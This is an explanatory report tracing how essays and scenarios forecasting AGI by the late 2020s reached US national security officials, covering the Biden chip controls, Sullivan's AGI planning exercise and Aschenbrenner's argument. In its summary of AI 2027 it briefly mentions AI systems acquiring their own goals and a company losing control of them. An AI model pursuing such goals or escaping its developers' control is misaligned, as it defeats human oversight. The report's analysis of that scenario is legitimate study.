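# How essays and scenarios predicting AGI by the late 2020s reached national security officials

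## The texts, their readers and what counts as influence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since 2024, several widely read essays and scenarios have raised the prospect of AGI before 2030. They describe it as a matter for governments because it would be a source of military power, a target for theft and possibly a danger to everyone. Some of these texts reached officials in Washington. It is hard to establish whether US policy would be any different without them, partly because people use "influence" to mean anything from a forwarded link to a new law.

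Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A short timeline is a forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years, or by about 2030 for texts written between 2024 and 2026.

### What the forecasts mean

Some authors define AGI more broadly than others. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In his first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he expects models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but he also describes AGI more broadly, as models as smart as experts that work beside people as colleagues. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for the national security site Lawfare, also used a broader definition, AI that automates complex knowledge work at or above human level. A model could do an AI researcher's work without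 meeting this broader definition.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A year earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he used a looser definition, AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

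The third much-read forecast, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a story about an American company that automates its own research and, in one of two endings, loses control of what it has built. Eli Lifland gave the team's current definitions in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026). AGI beats the top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence must beat the best human by twice the margin that separates the best human from the median one. An official who hears "2027" from Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the *AI 2027* team has therefore heard three different predictions, and Aschenbrenner's could come true without the other two.

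The year in the title of *AI 2027* is also misleading because it was the team's mode, the single most likely year for AGI, at publication. Their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were later, as they explained in a note of November 2025. The median is later than the mode because AGI might take decades. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, told AXRP that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was 2028 at publication and had since moved to about 2030. Lifland's own median was 2034 or 2035, which is not a short timeline by the 2030 yardstick, although his most likely year is still 2028 or 2029. He also said that readers focused on the date more than the team had expected.

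*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated story that its writers offer as one plausible path. The team wrote it period by period, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They tried to get the large points right and accepted that many details would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would have the particular goals described in the story.

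Civil servants often understand "scenario" in a different sense from the one in *AI 2027*. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that differ on six uncertainties, such as the pace of progress and how much countries cooperate. AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030 in only one of them. The office attaches no probabilities to the futures and wants departments to test their policies against the whole set. A planner who expects the same kind of document from *AI 2027* will find a single sequence of events that forks near the end. Readers who treat that sequence as prophecy are more certain of it than the team was.

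### The main texts

In later texts, the same people call for more government action. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, calls its sequel, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group shared it first with Axios, whose *First look* (2026) appeared on July 9. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside testers examine the most capable models and that the government have power to block their release. He also wants tighter export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to certain countries, chiefly China.

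The texts vary greatly in length. *Situational Awareness* runs to 165 pages and 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *The Adolescence of Technology* runs to 20,000 words, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). The piece on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, which matters for a busy official.

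| Text | Author | Date | Length | Forecast | Policy request | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 165 pages | AGI by 2027, superintelligence by the end of the decade | Secure AI companies against Chinese theft; stay ahead of China | Anyone outside a few hundred insiders |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Amodei | January 2025 | About 3,000 words | 2026–2027 | Well-enforced chip controls on China | People debating those controls |
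| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Long web scenario, two endings | AGI and superintelligence in 2027 | None | Policymakers, AI companies, researchers, the public |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei | January 2026 | 20,000 words | Possibly within 1–2 years | No chips, chip-making tools or data centers for China's rulers; limits on AI surveillance at home | The public, with US policymakers in view |
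| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | 2026 | About 5,500 words | Within a year or two, if trends hold | Mandatory model testing; tighter chip controls | US policymakers |
| *AI 2040* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Long web scenario | Superintelligence in 2030 without intervention | A joint US-Chinese delay to 2040 | US policymakers |

The intended readers listed in the table are partly inferred. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he wanted to "jolt people awake", which could apply to nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project is more explicit. Its website lists the people it hopes to help, with policymakers first, ahead of AI companies, researchers and the general public.

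Similar forecasts can lead to different policy requests. Amodei and Kokotajlo's group start from about the same early date, but Amodei concludes that the US should deny China chips, while Kokotajlo's group concludes that the US should make a deal with China. An official's belief in AGI by 2028 therefore would not show which policy the official would back.

### Who the officials are and what they can decide

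The White House National Security Council (NSC) brings together the president, the vice president and the cabinet members responsible for defense and foreign affairs. Its staff write options papers and draft the directives that the president signs. They can put a subject on the agenda or keep it off, but the directives bind only the executive branch.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export license and, together with other departments, who gets one. It can change a rule without a vote in Congress, and the White House can make it reverse the change.

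Members of Congress vote on bills and budgets and can summon witnesses. One member acting alone can question a witness, send a letter or introduce a bill, but none of these changes policy by itself. Committee staff help choose witnesses and write much of the text, so a staffer who has read an essay may matter more than the member who quotes it. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, about as long as he thinks it takes AI to go from "an amusing toy" to a match for the best human minds.

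Congress also sets up advisory commissions, such as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to study a subject and publish recommendations. The commissioners choose the recommendations, which lawmakers are free to ignore.

Some of these offices leave much more of a public record than others. Hearings produce transcripts and commissions publish reports. But NSC papers are mostly presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after an administration ends, and secrecy rules can keep them closed for longer. Citations are therefore easiest to find in Congress, while the White House and the Commerce Department make the quickest decisions.

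### Five levels of influence

It helps to split "influence" into five levels, each with its own evidence. An invented case can illustrate all five. In it, an essay called "The Short Road" forecasts AGI by 2028 and urges the Commerce Department to stop sales of one chip, the K9, to China. The case also includes Pruitt, a fictional director on the NSC staff.

1. **Circulation** means that the text got to where officials could see it. An email, a reading list or a count of downloads is enough. A friend at a think tank sends Pruitt the link, and the email proves that the link reached her inbox.
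2. **Readership** means that the official read it, or a good part of it. The best evidence is her own word, or a remark about some detail that the press summaries left out. Pruitt tells a conference that she read "The Short Road" on a flight and disputes a figure in its appendix.
3. **Citation** means that she names the text in a memo, a speech or a hearing, or repeats a passage that can only have come from it. Pruitt quotes the 2028 forecast in a memo. Had an assistant put the quotation there, the memo would show citation without readership.
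4. **Changed belief** takes two dated records on the same question, one from before the reading and one from after. In March Pruitt wrote that AGI was decades away; in August she told colleagues to plan for 2028. There must also be some reason to credit the essay rather than whatever else happened between March and August, such as a classified briefing or the release of a startling new model.
5. **Changed decision** means that an office did something it would not otherwise have done. In October the Commerce Department blocks the K9. Good evidence would be an earlier draft of the rule without the K9, a note in which Pruitt asks for the addition and gives the essay's reason, and a colleague who remembers the argument. If the department had already drafted the ban in January, before "The Short Road" came out, the essay changed Pruitt's mind and left the policy where it was.

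The last level depends on a comparison with something that did not happen, so political scientists use process tracing, in which researchers work out what evidence each rival explanation would leave behind. Influence can also skip levels. An official can absorb an argument from a colleague who read the essay and act on it without ever opening or mentioning the text.

Claims about the real texts often confuse circulation, readership and influence on belief. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about the sequel, describes *AI 2027* as "a scenario read by millions", including Vice President JD Vance. A figure in the millions for a web page usually counts visits, which measure circulation. The claim that Vance read it is about readership and needs different evidence. Neither claim shows what he came to believe. Lifland's account to AXRP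 is more modest. He said the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and he thinks many readers moved toward "it could happen quickly", but he was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Officials rarely say what influenced them. Those who do may name a respectable source for a view they already held, or leave out the secret briefing that persuaded them.

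Authors gain from looking influential. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay, so each reader he convinced was also a possible investor. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on donations, and having a vice president as a reader presumably helps it raise them. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that the export controls he advocates would hold back. These interests are a reason to seek independent confirmation when authors or their friends describe a text's effect, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

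Critics who blame these texts for pushing the US into a race with China have a reason to exaggerate the texts' influence, just as admirers do, because their accusation depends on it. So when an admirer and a critic agree that an essay changed Washington, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Amodei does not fit the pattern well, because he has written about his own lack of effect. In January 2026 he called the attempt to wake people up "possibly futile" and wrote that many US policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about. Later that year he found them more open to action. He credited plain evidence of AI's power, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed how much damage such systems could do to computer security. Because Anthropic built that model, Amodei also has an interest in crediting it. Still, his account points to the alternative explanation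 that is hardest to rule out. An official who read an essay in January and thought differently by June had also seen what the new models could do, and that may have caused the change.

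## What the Biden White House expected before the essays appeared

When *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024, a small group in President Biden's White House had thought for about three years that AI might soon become powerful enough to give one country a lasting advantage over its rivals. They had cut China off from the best AI chips partly for that reason. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to January 2025, had also made government agencies plan for the arrival of AGI.

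### The chip controls of October 2022

The chip controls grew out of writing that predates the essays. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, published in August 2025 and based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, traces the controls to papers written in 2020 by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny had founded the center in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose interests include the risks of advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a report urging the US and its allies to coordinate the terms on which they sold leading AI chips to China. Saif Khan co-wrote one that proposed controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would keep depending on democracies for the best chips. Ben Buchanan identified computing power as a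 key input to AI and warned that the US was running out of time to restrict China's access to it.

Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and Matheny all went on to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. These papers led to a policy mainly because the four got those jobs, so no official had to be persuaded by a stranger's long essay.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the NSC for almost three years, described the group's reasoning to Sebastian Mallaby in 2026, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. In 2021 and 2022, their theory was that the scaling laws would hold, meaning that AI models would keep improving predictably as developers trained them with more computing power and data. If so, AI that looked mediocre in 2021 could become extremely good within a few years, and whoever had the most chips would have the best AI. The US and its allies controlled the supply of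 both the chips and the machines that make them.

Some of McGuire's colleagues were certain that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility. They could still agree on the policy because they expected the controls to be worth imposing whether or not AI took off. An official therefore didn't need to expect AGI by any particular year to support the controls.

WIRED found the same mixture of motives. Some former officials had AGI explicitly in mind, while others worried about particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking or designing biological weapons. Others cared mainly about a Chinese supercomputer that, according to press reports, helped the Chinese military develop hypersonic missiles. The Commerce Department wanted a narrower list of restricted goods than the White House did. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later told the Wall Street Journal that holding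 China back was "a fool's errand".

In July 2021, Sullivan was already describing rivals who dominated critical supply chains and used them to coerce other countries, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (2021). Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, took office that spring, and Chhabra and Matheny soon told him over breakfast that they were planning something big. Biden had presumably approved the aim and left the details open to debate.

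On September 16, 2022, Sullivan publicly announced the new aim. The US had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He described China, without naming it, as a competitor set on overtaking the US and ready to spend almost without limit. He didn't mention AGI, and he described AI as one of several computing technologies, which he listed alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He mentioned the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, but only to point out that Congress was spending more on the chip industry than the project had cost in real terms.

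Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department issued the rules. They required licenses to sell China advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and certain chipmaking tools. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited military uses, including weapons of mass destruction and faster battlefield decisions, as well as human rights abuses. One official mentioned that China wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but the announcement again did not mention AGI. Analysts outside government still saw at once that AI was a main target. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the rules as a policy on AI as well as on semiconductors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

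The public documents from 2022 show that officials were determined to stay far ahead of China in chips, but the evidence that they were thinking about AGI comes from interviews they gave in 2025 and 2026. This is a real weakness, because by 2025 "AGI" was an everyday word in Washington, and a former official who remembers having seen it coming looks wise. The recollections are more credible because the 2020 papers show that several of these people were already treating computing power as the key to AI, and because the former officials don't all tell the same flattering story. Some told WIRED that their worries weren't directly about AI at all. It seems safe to say that the group expected rapid progress driven by computing power, but how many of them expected AGI, and when, is much less certain.

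### Sullivan's planning exercise

The best evidence that AGI itself was on the agenda is an exercise that Sullivan started in 2022 and described to TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025. He brought several agencies together in the White House Situation Room to plan for the possibility that AGI would arrive. The participants came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. They tried to anticipate what the US and China would each do, and Sullivan said they simulated how a race between the two countries might go under different circumstances.

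The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't tell TIME how the scenarios ended. In an interview for The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* in January 2026, he revealed that every scenario was based on the assumption that the US would keep its export controls. Nobody had considered that a later president might loosen them, as Donald Trump did in 2025, and Sullivan called this possibly "a failure of imagination". His remark also suggests that the administration had decided on the controls before at least some of the sessions, in which case they didn't come from the exercise.

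Both articles rely on Sullivan's account of the exercise, and The Verge's reporter started from the TIME interview. Nobody else has publicly confirmed that the exercise took place, though Sullivan named six participating agencies, any of which could contradict him. If his account is right, the most senior security official in the White House was taking AGI seriously about two years before Aschenbrenner published anything about it.

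But an official can prepare for AGI without expecting it soon. In the summer of 2025 Sullivan told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that as national security adviser he had treated transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility". He would not say it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagreed.

### Ben Buchanan and Ezra Klein

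Ben Buchanan, one of the Georgetown researchers, became the White House special adviser on AI. After leaving office, he contacted Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcast host, to warn him about what was coming. Klein interviewed him in March 2025, and the interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), is the fullest public account of what a senior Biden official expected.

Buchanan expected "extraordinarily capable" AI systems in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He disliked the term AGI but was willing to apply it loosely. He defined it in the usual way, as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, and said he wasn't sure the world would quite see one in the next four years or so. He expected something like it, with remarkable breadth and better-than-human performance in some fields, which is a weaker forecast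 than the episode's title suggests.

Buchanan gave two sources for the forecast. The first was what he called trend lines, which he said had looked very clear from inside the White House, where he had no product to sell. He didn't say which trends he meant, but they were probably the scaling laws McGuire described. The second was the AI companies. He said their leaders had seldom lobbied him for a particular policy, but had told him that AGI was coming much sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready. He cited no intelligence assessment for the forecast, although the White House did follow Chinese developers. It had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, more than a year before the company became famous.

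The companies' warnings and the trend of improving AI models are less independent than Buchanan's account suggests. The companies build those models, so an official who checks the warnings against the trend is partly checking them against the companies' own results. Buchanan's earlier research also made him readier than most officials to believe that more computing power would mean much better AI.

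Klein believed the forecast but had doubts about the race with China. He asked why it mattered so much to get to AGI first, which he called the one priority that nobody in Washington disputed. Buchanan answered with a speech by President Kennedy about space. Kennedy had argued that technology has no conscience, so the US had to lead in order to help decide whether it served peace or war. As an example, Buchanan said he didn't want to live in a world where China had much more powerful AI for hacking into networks than the US did.

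Klein then said that the US and China were rushing to hand decisions to a technology neither understood, each for fear that the other would do so first. Buchanan said he shared much of this discomfort, and that export controls appealed to him partly because they slowed China without requiring the US to speed up. Ideally, he said, the US would use its lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China. Klein replied that Buchanan was no longer in power. This is a serious problem for the argument, because whoever is in power decides how to use the lead. Buchanan could only say that the Trump administration hadn't yet repealed the limits on military AI that Biden had signed in 2024.

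Klein also objected that the controls themselves might have made China a fiercer competitor. Before entering government, Buchanan had studied the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms itself. He accepted that the two countries probably misunderstood each other to some degree, but said that refusing to sell your best technology isn't a declaration of war, or even of a cold war. When Klein insisted that the Chinese government understood perfectly well what the United States was doing, Buchanan conceded that the Chinese surely saw it that way to some degree. He pointed out that he had also flown to Geneva to talk with Chinese officials about AI safety, and said he didn't regret the controls "for a second".

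Sullivan's answer is coherent, but it doesn't resolve Klein's worry. Talks in Geneva may make a race less dangerous, but they don't show that the controls left China's determination unchanged. He had better arguments on this point. He told The Verge that China's leaders had set out to end their dependence on American chips long before the controls existed, and he told Labenz he had seen no sign that they had decided to go to war over them.

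Klein asked why people who expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history had so few plans for it. Buchanan thought it reasonable to see AGI coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. The White House had talked to economists about lost jobs in 2023 and 2024, but any real response would have needed Congress, so he called the talks more of an intellectual exercise than a policy exercise. He and his colleagues had been "building a foundation" for something they didn't expect to arrive while they were in office. Their expectation of powerful AI led to strong action on chips, where there were also ordinary military reasons to act and the president could do it alone, but to very little on jobs.

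### Whether any official credits an essay

None of the Biden officials in these interviews names one of the essays as an influence on what the administration did. The only AI essay Buchanan mentions is *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. Buchanan cites it to show that the Biden team cared about the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and says they could agree with a lot of it. He has probably read the essay, but he doesn't say it changed his mind.

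Labenz asked Sullivan what had most informed his thinking, and whether "manifesto type documents" were affecting the debate in Washington. Sullivan said he had met the heads of all the leading AI companies, technologists who doubted the predictions, investors and academics, and had consulted the security agencies. He didn't mention a document. Later he said that demonstrations of AI models, going back to early in his time in office, had made an impression on him that a description could not. When Labenz summarized a passage of *Machines of Loving Grace* about using a chip lead to make China give up competing with democracies, Sullivan said that he opposed regime change as a policy, but gave no sign of having read the essay.

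He had read *AI 2027*, though. He told Labenz that he had "shared it extremely broadly" and had called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it entirely credible and others less so. His first-hand account is unusually good evidence of readership. But the scenario appeared in April 2025, about three months after he left the White House, so it could not have influenced his decisions there.

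A few interviews can't prove that no essay mattered, since officials rarely say what influenced them. The meetings also make the essays' effect harder to isolate, because an official whose views matched an essay exactly might have got them from its author in person. Sullivan, for example, could hear Amodei's forecast from Amodei himself.

### What the dates rule out

Texts published from June 2024 onward can't have caused the October 2022 controls, the exercise held that year, or the first tightening of the controls in October 2023. They also can't have introduced the White House to the idea of AGI or to the goal of a large lead over China. This matters for the later charge that they turned AI into a race.

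The essays could have influenced policy during the last seven months of Biden's term. In October 2024 he signed a memorandum on AI and national security that told the security agencies to adopt AI faster and offered AI companies help protecting their work from theft. Aschenbrenner had made better protection against Chinese theft one of his main demands four months earlier. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), which launched the memorandum, Sullivan said he had been grappling with AI since he took the job. The administration tightened the chip controls again in December. No one has published an early draft that would show whether an essay changed any of these policies.

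The essays could also have strengthened a view that officials already held. McGuire's colleagues ranged from convinced to merely hopeful about the scaling laws, and a detailed argument for AGI by 2027 might have moved a few of the doubters or given the believers a date to use in meetings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sullivan called reporters three days before he left office to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. That warning was starker than anything in his September 2022 speech, but the essays may not explain the change. He started the AGI exercise in the same year as the speech, so his public words were a poor guide to his private thinking, and he had watched the models improve for more than two years since then.

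Only a few people held these views, and nearly all of them had left the White House by January 2025. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, told TIME that most of that administration thought talk of AI rapidly improving itself was overblown. Even if an essay contained little that was new to Sullivan's staff, it could still have been new to their successors or to members of Congress.

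## "Situational Awareness" and its readers in Washington

*Situational Awareness* gave a year for the arrival of AGI, which Sullivan's staff had mostly left vague, and anyone could forward it. Aschenbrenner published it in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He argues that growth in computing will lead to AGI by 2027, and that AGI will lead to superintelligence by about 2030. He expects superintelligence to give its owner such a large military advantage that the US government will take charge of building it. Each step needs its own evidence, so a reader can accept the first and still reject the others.

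### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he adds up the progress OpenAI's models made from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and argues that AI will advance about as much again by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner starts with computing power. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2. Over the long run, the computing used to train leading models has grown more slowly, roughly tripling each year. Algorithms improve at a similar rate, so each year developers need only about a third as much computing to reach the same performance. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in what he calls "effective compute."

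| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| More efficient algorithms | 1–2 orders | 1–3 orders, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (both together) | 4.5–6 orders | 3–6 orders, best guess 5 |
| Better use of models | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote employee |

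If computing power and algorithms each improved by half an order of magnitude a year, their combined gain over four years would be 10,000-fold, 100-fold from each. Aschenbrenner's best guess is 100,000-fold. The extra factor of ten seems to come from the larger of his two estimates for computing power, which requires a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called that plausible, and thought a cluster costing tens of billions very likely. His best guess therefore depends on a spending boom as well as on past trends continuing.

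Aschenbrenner calls better use of the models "unhobbling" and admits that it is the hardest part to quantify. Having a model write out its reasoning step by step can help as much on math problems as ten times more computing. On tasks set by METR, an organization that tests AI models, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5 percent, the version OpenAI released scored 20 percent, and further training and better tools raised the score to nearly 40 percent. Aschenbrenner expected another large gain from letting models think for longer. He equates the few hundred tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning that GPT-4 could use well to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens to months of work.

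The loosest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is the step from effective compute to intelligence. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. Researchers can estimate effective compute, but they have no scale for checking whether the gap between a preschooler and a high schooler equals the gap between a high schooler and an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner calls such comparisons difficult and flawed.

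He also warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". He still thought AGI was most likely to arrive this decade, because spending on computing couldn't keep growing so fast afterward. Companies might spend $100 billion or even $1 trillion on a cluster by 2030, but they could hardly spend much more. If that growth didn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he thought AGI might be a long way off.

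### From AGI to a government project

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next step is for AGI to do AI research. Aschenbrenner estimates that companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon at more than ten times human speed. This work would not require robots, because AI researchers work on computers. He thinks they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. At the current half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress would add another five orders of magnitude, as much as he forecasts from GPT-4 to AGI.

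Researchers need computing power for experiments, and a million times more researchers would not bring a million times more chips, so Aschenbrenner claimed only a tenfold speedup in AI progress. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of AI researchers at universities contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Aschenbrenner still expected the speedup by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

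In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. The American-led coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence would greatly speed up weapons research. It might even let a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines, which would end nuclear deterrence. The step from superintelligence to military dominance has the least evidence behind it. A new weapon still has to be tested and produced, and his answer, that robots will build the factories, is another forecast.

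Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up because it could already make adequate chips, built power plants faster than the US, and could steal the algorithms. He considered a safety treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He instead wanted the US to have a lead of about two years, so that American developers could slow down if their systems looked dangerous. Once the US was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

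*Lock Down the Labs* argues that this lead depends on keeping secrets. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy. Aschenbrenner worried even more about algorithms, because an employee could explain the key ideas in a conversation. He guessed that US chip controls had roughly tripled Chinese developers' computing costs, but that American companies were leaking algorithms that could offset the increase. He predicted that these companies would leak key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. To prevent this, he wanted strict vetting of staff, data centers cut off from the internet, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. He thought companies could do this only with the government's help.

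In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that a government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily. He doesn't insist on nationalization, and says the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He calls this a description of what will happen, although he spends most of the chapter arguing that it should happen.

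### Why it suited security officials

A security official would have known much of the history that "Situational Awareness" and its press coverage draw on. Fortune compares the essay to the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which warned Washington about the Soviet Union in 1946. Aschenbrenner himself draws a comparison to the atomic bomb. He recounts how, in 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that could help make a bomb. A German scientist measured graphite wrongly and, with no published figure to check against, led the German program into a dead end. The story suggests that a single secret can decide a race between great powers.

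Officials could also judge the argument about espionage without understanding neural networks. They could see that a startup with hardly any background checks would struggle to keep secrets from China's Ministry of State Security. Intelligence agencies already used the proposed remedies, which would give them a larger role. Officials who had worked on chip controls had another reason to pay attention, since leaked algorithms could undo their work.

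Aschenbrenner also claimed that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, could see what was coming. He compared their position to his own in February 2020, when he expected the pandemic to shut down the country and few others took it seriously. The claim flatters readers who agree and makes the argument harder to challenge, because he can explain away doubters as people who haven't seen it yet. A longtime expert on AI governance told Fortune that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading companies and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well.

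Aschenbrenner wrote that his sources were public information, his own ideas, general knowledge in the field and San Francisco gossip, though his time at OpenAI made him look like an insider with secrets to tell. The security chapter also touches on his dispute with OpenAI. He says that the company fired him mainly over a memo calling its security "egregiously insufficient". The company cited a leak of internal information and denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

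### Who is known to have read it

Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media in September 2024. She had worked in the White House during her father's first term but held no office when she posted. Her post shows that the essay had reached the Trump family before the election and suggests that she had read at least some of it, but it doesn't show that her father or any of his future officials had read it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), about a possible national effort, apparently cites her post as a sign of interest in Washington. It links to the post alongside the essay and the 2024 report of the US-China commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

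Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed "Situational Awareness" around, but it names none of them. It describes its sources as more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and acquaintances of Aschenbrenner, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders, and does not mention officials among them. The claim is plausible but thinly sourced, and confirmation from even one of those officials would make it evidence that the essay circulated. Fortune also reports that Aschenbrenner holds private discussions with policymakers, again without naming them.

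Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told the magazine that when he read "Situational Awareness," he sensed that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide that it required action. He was recalling a prediction more than a year later, though people who retell it can easily turn it into a report that a general did so.

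There is better evidence that the essay circulated among people who write about policy. Axios summarized it for a general audience within three weeks. Within two months, Lawfare, which many national security lawyers read, published Kannegieter's long rebuttal, partly for policymakers who had to assess the argument. Publishing such a long rebuttal suggests that people in the field were discussing the essay.

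Similar wording is poor evidence that a writer had read "Situational Awareness". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI. Aschenbrenner uses almost the same words, but "Free World" dates from the Cold War and many other people were describing a race.

### Kannegieter's objections

Kannegieter accepted that AGI might come eventually. He objected to the 2027 date because he thought Aschenbrenner took for granted that researchers would solve several open problems in time. He cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated that the chance of automating work like their own would not reach 50% until 2060, though he noted that the survey might have its own biases.

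Kannegieter's central objection was that large language models can't reason and only reproduce patterns in their training data. He pointed out that models trained on "A is B" often couldn't work out that B is A. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic dropped sharply on five-digit numbers. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. These were real weaknesses in mid-2024, but the conclusion he drew from them has not held up. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only repeats patterns.

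Kannegieter was more accurate about data. He doubted that developers could keep improving models once they ran short of good text, and wrote that more computing alone would not produce AGI in three years "without additional innovation". Developers did need something new, and they found it largely in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for success. But Aschenbrenner had already listed reinforcement learning among the likely ways around the shortage, and Kannegieter had dismissed the list as faith that researchers would find a solution.

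Kannegieter's most durable objection is that models are unreliable. They make things up, a problem Aschenbrenner mentions by name only once in 165 pages. An AI researcher that invented even a small share of its results and then built on them would soon be useless. By late 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the leading companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still fail at many of the research tasks staff give them, and people direct much of the work. So AGI in 2027 is possible but far from certain, and a forecast of 2060 now looks much too late.

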